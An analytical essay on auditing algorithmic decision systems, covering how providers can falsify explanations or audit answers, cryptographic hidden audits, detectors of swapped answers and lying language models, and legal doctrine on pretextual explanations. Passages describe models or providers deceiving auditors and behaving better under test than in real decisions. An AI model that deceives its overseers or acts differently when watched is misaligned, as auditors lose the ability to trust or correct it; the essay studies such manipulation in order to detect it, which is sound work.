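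The part of the explanation that the auditor has checked still helps by showing where the border is. Most random pairs are far from it and get the same decision whatever their postcodes. But an applicant with €5,900 more income than the real one would be just short of approval in the penalised district and well above the pass mark elsewhere, so changing her postcode reveals the penalty at once. The auditor could also find the border without the bank's help, by starting with incomes of €42,000 and €52,000 and repeatedly halving the range. This takes seven queries to locate the border to within €100, so the bank's letter saves only a few queries.

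### Finding out what produces a gap

Explanations may be more valuable for deciding what to test. An outcome test can show that the bank approves fewer people from one district, but a bank with no postcode penalty would show a gap too if people in that district earned less. To find the cause, the auditor has to vary the right features. Some rules only show up when several features change together, and with 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to try. If a feature attribution picks out three features, only three pairs are left.

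An auditor shouldn't let the bank choose, because the bank would leave out whatever it wanted to hide. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested what happens when the auditor produces the explanations. They trained eight models on stroke patients' records to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some flawed models underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump, for example at a certain age.

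The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions. Liu and Yang asked it to explain each model and list its problems, without telling it that some had planted flaws. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The surrogates it wrote as explanations were also accurate, accounting for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9 per cent for a human analyst's standard formula. However, they were longer, typically with 128 terms to the formula's 42.

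Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24 without explaining anything, but they already knew which three kinds of flaw to look for. If an auditor already suspects the postcode, an explanation is unlikely to work better than a direct test. Explanations are most useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to suspect.

Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the language model's reports against the models, and 60 per cent failed. Most of these described something real but too small to count, typically a step that would move a 50 per cent risk to about 54 per cent. But 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor with query access can test each report and discard those that fail, so false leads take time but needn't result in false accusations.

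An accurate explanation of a model can also be a poor guide to the people the model describes. Only 11 per cent of the unexpected relationships that the language model found in the unflawed models held for later patients, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen relationships. Similarly, a postcode penalty in a bank's model doesn't show that people from that postcode are worse at repaying loans.

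### When the explanation and the outcomes disagree

An auditor who ignores the bank's explanation cannot notice when it contradicts the bank's decisions. In the example with 1,000 firms, suppose that half of the 200 discriminating firms manipulate their explanations. Suppose also that an outcome test flags 60 per cent of discriminating firms and 10 per cent of fair ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If the errors of the test and of the explanations are unrelated, 142 firms will have a clean explanation but be flagged by the test. Of these, 60 are manipulators, 6 discriminate but gave honest explanations, and 76 are fair. A firm with this mismatch therefore has a 42 per cent chance of having manipulated its explanation, compared with 10 per cent for all firms.

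That is evidence, though far from proof, of something an outcome test alone can't show. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend judging separately whether a provider is unfair and whether it has manipulated the audit, because the law should respond differently to each.

An auditor who checks a provider's decisions against a second, independent source first has to know how many mismatches an honest provider would produce. In an experiment on the Adult Income dataset, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time, so an honest provider should produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and one that falsified a tenth of its answers about 19. With 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries, the method detected manipulation in 70 per cent of trials.

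The provider must not influence how many mismatches count as normal. If it could persuade the auditor that guessing gender from names is right only 85 per cent of the time, 19 mismatches would look unremarkable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this kind of influence can manipulate its answers undetectably.

### Providers can game outcome tests too

Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to test the decisions, but a provider can falsify those too if it knows which ones the auditor will check. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta found out which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found.

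A provider may need very few false answers to hide a gap in approval rates between two groups. If an auditor checks 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so the provider can hide a gap of 1 point by changing two of the 400 answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the auditor's choice of cases:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
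2. The provider records its model's decision on every case and commits to the whole table, so that it can't change an entry later.
3. The auditor picks cases at random and looks up the decisions by private information retrieval. In this cryptographic method, the auditor sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer runs it against the entire table, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The provider never learns which entries the auditor read.
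4. The auditor includes some cases whose real decisions are already known from elsewhere, such as the provider's public service. If the table disagrees with any of these, the provider has cheated.

The lookups are quick, at about a tenth of a second each for a table of one gigabyte. The chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m is the number of falsified answers, n is the number of cases among which the provider has to spread them, k is the number of check cases, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check case. The table gives calculated results for a provider that wants to hide half its parity gap, with 50 check cases and q = 0.8. HateDay is a collection of social media posts, and the groups there are languages.

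| Dataset and groups | Falsified answers, ordinary audit | Falsified answers, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of falsified answers quadruples, but the candidate set is twice the size of the audit sample, so the share of false answers only doubles. Detection stays poor for HateDay because the gap is under 1 percentage point and the smaller group makes up only 8 per cent of the posts.

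These figures probably overstate the benefit. The theorem behind them gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass the audit, but fewer might also be enough. The gaps in the experiments were also too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply, so Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider would eliminate its whole gap instead of half. A provider prepared to risk failing the audit could falsify fewer answers. For race on COMPAS, a rough calculation suggests that by balancing this risk against the risk of being caught falsifying answers, it could succeed in cheating about one time in five, compared with one in three in the ordinary audit and the one in ten implied by the table.

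In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor instead starts with the set of models someone might reasonably use for the task and treats answers that fit none of them as suspicious. Godinot and colleagues point out that this works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

### What deeper access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than a model's decisions. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups, deeper access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Asking more questions reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the auditor's own model was large enough to use the answers. If the provider is honest, this supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to query the model and measure the outcomes.

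It was different when the provider might have replaced the model's answer with its answer to another input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each real input, they chose the most similar substitute that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They scored detectors by the chance that a detector rates a swapped answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

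| What the auditor sees | Average gain in the detector's score |
|---|---|
| The decision only | none (score about 0.50) |
| Also the model's raw score | +0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | +0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | almost none |
| Also the first hidden layer | +0.05 |

When the detector had only the decisions, adding queries or making it larger made no difference. Even with every layer, the average score was only about 0.69. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and carries traces of which input the model processed. The provider could try to falsify the layers too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a decision.

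The researchers deliberately made the swaps hard to detect. When they didn't match the confidence of the two answers, the raw score was enough to detect the swaps almost perfectly. But a detector may recognise only the kind of deception it has seen before. In a separate test on language models that lied, detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types.

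### Combining explanations with outcomes

An auditor who has both an outcome test and an explanation can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the two results are independent, given whether the firm discriminates. If a flagged outcome has a ratio of 6 and an incriminating explanation has a ratio of 9, the product is 54, which would raise a 20 per cent chance that the firm discriminates to 93 per cent.

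This is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a fair firm wrongly flagged by the outcome test is no more likely than other fair firms to get an incriminating explanation. Suppose instead that complainants build a sample from a bank's worst cases, and that both the outcome test and the explanation rely on it. The sample could then make a fair bank look guilty in both results.

The outcome test flags 60 per cent of discriminating firms and 10 per cent of fair ones, a ratio of 6. Explanations are incriminating for 45 per cent and 5 per cent, a ratio of 9. In the worst case, the errors overlap completely, and the outcome test also flags every firm with an incriminating explanation. Both results then occur for 45 per cent of discriminating firms and 5 per cent of fair ones, so adding the explanation raises the ratio only from 6 to 9, instead of to 54.

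| Results | Chance of discrimination, independent errors | Chance of discrimination, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both incriminating | 93% | 69% |
| Both clean | 6% | 10% |

The same thing can happen in the bank's favour. If the bank chose the sample, a clean outcome test alone reduces the chance to 10 per cent, and a clean explanation does not reduce it further when the errors overlap completely.

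An auditor can make the errors more independent by taking the outcomes from customers' own records and computing the explanation from queries to the model. Using two different methods on the bank's interface helps less, because both will describe the wrong model if the bank has put a substitute behind that interface.

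## How do courts treat explanations from a party with something to hide?

Courts have long dealt with explanations from people who stand to lose by telling the truth. Under US employment law, an accused employer is under pressure to explain itself, and the employee can use the explanation as evidence if it turns out to be false. Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, would have examiners ignore such explanations.

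### The employer has to give a reason

Employees who allege intentional discrimination rarely have direct proof of the employer's motive, so US courts let them begin with a few basic facts. In the Supreme Court case *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), Roger Reeves showed that he was over 40 and qualified for his job, and that the company had fired him and replaced him with people in their thirties.

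Such facts create a presumption of discrimination. If the employee establishes them and the employer offers no reason, the employer loses. To remove the presumption, the employer only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason. The court does not yet ask whether the reason is believable. The employee can then try to show that it is a pretext, meaning a false reason that covers up discrimination. The employee has the burden of proving discrimination throughout.

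At this first stage, the employer's reason has almost no evidential weight. Its main use is to give the employee something definite to disprove.

### When the reason turns out to be false

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a false reason proves in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until new managers arrived in 1984. They disciplined him repeatedly, demoted him and then fired him, citing rule violations by his staff and a threat he had made to his supervisor during a quarrel. The trial judge found that these were not the real reasons. The managers had punished no other supervisor for violations by staff, they had overlooked worse conduct by his colleagues, and his supervisor had deliberately provoked the quarrel. Hicks still lost because he had not proved that the campaign against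 him was racial rather than personal.

The Supreme Court held 5–4 that an employee who disproves the employer's reasons does not automatically win. A judge or jury may infer discrimination from the false reasons but does not have to.

Reeves's employer said it had fired him for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Most of the supposed errors concerned workers he had recorded as arriving at 7 a.m. for a 7 a.m. shift. Reeves and another supervisor testified that the time clock often failed, so they checked who was at work and wrote in the time themselves. The jury believed Reeves, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it wanted further evidence that his age was the motive. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and ruled that employees do not always need that further evidence.

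The Supreme Court gave two reasons why an employer's false explanation can be evidence of discrimination. First, dishonesty about an important fact can be evidence of guilt. Second, the employer is in the best position to say why it acted, so if its stated reason is disproved, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left. The inference is weak if the employer lied to hide something other than discrimination.

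The rule makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios, though courts don't normally calculate them. Suppose employees can disprove the stated reasons of 60 per cent of employers that discriminate and 15 per cent of those that don't. A disproved reason then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the other facts put the chance of discrimination at 30 per cent, the disproved reason raises it to 63 per cent. That is enough in a civil case, where the employee must show that discrimination is more likely than not. If the other facts put the chance at 15 per cent, it rises only to 41 per cent, and the employee loses.

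*Reeves* also limits how far employers can rely on their own testimony. A judge deciding whether to take a case away from the jury must disregard evidence for the employer that the jury could reject. But the judge should accept evidence that nobody has contradicted or discredited, at least if it comes from disinterested witnesses. By analogy, a bank's own SHAP values should not be enough to end a case before trial, but an independent auditor's unchallenged results might help end it.

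### Reasons that change

Reeves testified that on the day the company fired him, a director blamed him for failing to report one worker's absence on two days. Reeves had been in hospital on both days. At trial the company complained about his record-keeping in general, and its president testified that Reeves had falsified pay records on purpose, but the company offered evidence only of inaccuracy. The Supreme Court mentioned these discrepancies among the evidence in Reeves's favour but made no separate rule about them.

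When an employer changes its reason, that counts against it because an employer that knows the real reason and has nothing to hide can usually repeat it, while one that made up its first reason may need another when the employee disproves it.

If the hypothetical bank first blamed the applicant's income and later her debts, she would have reason to be suspicious, but less reason than Reeves had, because honest explanations can also vary between runs and methods. The change would be much stronger evidence against the bank if the rules fixed the method, the settings and the random draw, because an honest bank could then reproduce its first answer exactly.

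### Where the comparison with algorithms breaks down

Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. Cross-examination mattered in *Reeves*, where the director who had ordered the check on attendance records admitted under questioning that the time clock sometimes malfunctioned. He also admitted that he had recommended putting Reeves on probation, after testifying that he hadn't. Nobody can cross-examine a LIME weight, though a lawyer can question the staff who chose LIME and its settings. An expert with query access can also change specific inputs and see how the model's output changes, and no human witness could answer such what-if questions as reliably.

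A false explanation from a tool also need not mean that anyone intended to deceive. LIME's formula may fit the model badly around one applicant. In *Hicks*, the majority rejected the idea that a company is lying whenever a court disbelieves its evidence, since the company often has to rely on an employee's account of his own state of mind. A bank that passes on the output of standard software could make the same defence. To show intent, the applicant would need evidence of how the bank arrived at its explanation, such as proof that it tried several methods and sent her the most flattering result. Proof that the bank built a model to fool LIME would be stronger, because that is hard to do by accident.

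The argument from elimination weakens most when a model made the decision. An employer normally knows why it fired someone, but a bank may not know why its model refused a loan. If the model uses dozens of features and the applicant disproves an explanation based on income, many innocent explanations remain. The dissenting judges in *Hicks* similarly objected that employees would have to disprove every innocent reason a court might find in the record.

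### The procedure "actually applied"

European law gives people a right to an explanation without requiring them to allege discrimination first. The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

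The Viennese court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was false. It feared that the right to an explanation would be useless if people could not check what companies told them. A court-appointed expert recommended that the company give her the formula, her own data and the value the formula assigned to each item. The expert also recommended that, to let her verify these, the company provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

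The Court of Justice ruled that people subject to fully automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula alone is not enough. It must also let them understand which of their data the company used. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to the customer, it had to explain how it reached the real one. The Court added that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

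Under this ruling, the invented bank would have to disclose that it had used the applicant's address. But it might list the address among 50 items without revealing the 8-point penalty, and then describe only the effect of a higher income. A court could find that inadequate, though the ruling doesn't settle how many variations a company has to describe or discuss tools such as LIME and SHAP. A surrogate that disagrees with the model one time in ten would be hard to defend as the procedure actually applied.

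The Court held that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or give the customer a general right to see other people's scores.

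This matters for the critique because a court with the formula and other people's scores could check whether an applicant's letter is true. The ruling requires courts to balance the interests involved, but does not expressly require them to test the explanation's accuracy.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation, which covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated. According to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a bank has to explain its decisions even if it bought the model from someone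 else.

As adopted in 2024, Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. It does not prescribe a method or give them a way to check the explanation.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the category that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is not directly delayed. But the delayed sections also define which systems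 count as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until then.

### A right to test the model

Stewart argues that people need evidence more than explanations, and proposes a right to question the model. Someone turned down by an algorithm would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model. They could change details of their application up to 50 times and see the resulting scores and rankings, but not the model's code. If the organisation had not kept the right version, the authorities would draw an inference against it.

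In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. An applicant would also have grounds for an appeal if a change moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points, even if the decision stayed the same.

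Stewart's proposal resembles Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants choose the counterfactuals, but Stewart specifies the legal consequences. A large difference creates a presumption that the organisation must rebut, similar to the law of pretext. The proposal may share a weakness with that law. US employers can remove the first presumption merely by producing evidence of a legitimate reason, and Stewart does not say what would count as an adequate justification. If the invented bank answered that people in the penalised district default more often, someone would still have to check whether that was true.

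Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms. The table shows how many of the resolved cases succeeded, grouped by the quality of the organisation's explanation and by whether the people affected obtained evidence about the system.

| Quality of explanation | With access to evidence | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
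| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with access won about equally often regardless of the quality of the explanation, but almost everyone without access lost, including all four who had received detailed explanations.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. The coding is also a problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people affected could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that already have a stronger case. The numbers are also small, and another table in the paper counts 11 resolved cases without access instead of 13.

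Fifty questions are enough to test each of 20 features once, but that leaves only 30 for the 190 possible pairs. Stewart also recognises that an organisation could make its model behave better during tests than in real decisions. The proposed safeguards are unannounced tests by regulators, logs that show whether the system treats test questions differently, and penalties if it does.

### Judging the reasons instead of the motive

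Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, want organisations to justify their decisions instead of explaining them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their view, LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot. They compare a good justification to a judge's written opinion. An appeals court asks whether the stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what motivated the judge.

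This approach seems to avoid the problem of manipulation when the question is whether an argument is sound, because people can assess it without trusting whoever makes it. If the bank says that heavy debts make default more likely, an independent expert can test the claim on lending records. Pretext cases, however, depend on the actual motive. Reeves could win by showing that the company did not fire him for poor record-keeping, even if that would have been a good reason to fire a supervisor.

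A justification also depends on facts that the organisation may control. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that says it treats the sickest flu patients first. An auditor would have to check whether it does, and whether its measure of sickness overlooks illness in Black patients. The auditor can therefore use the justification to decide which outcomes to examine, but not as a substitute for examining them. If the hospital later decides to treat the poorest patients first, Babic and colleagues think it should disclose the change and may have to justify it, much as an employer has to account for a new reason.

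They concede that organisations can give false justifications, but argue that stating a justification at least exposes the decision to scrutiny. In a footnote, they allow an exception for a trial judge who has taken a bribe, since the appeals court would want to know. A bank writing to someone who may sue it also has a financial interest in what it says, so its motive is hard to disregard.
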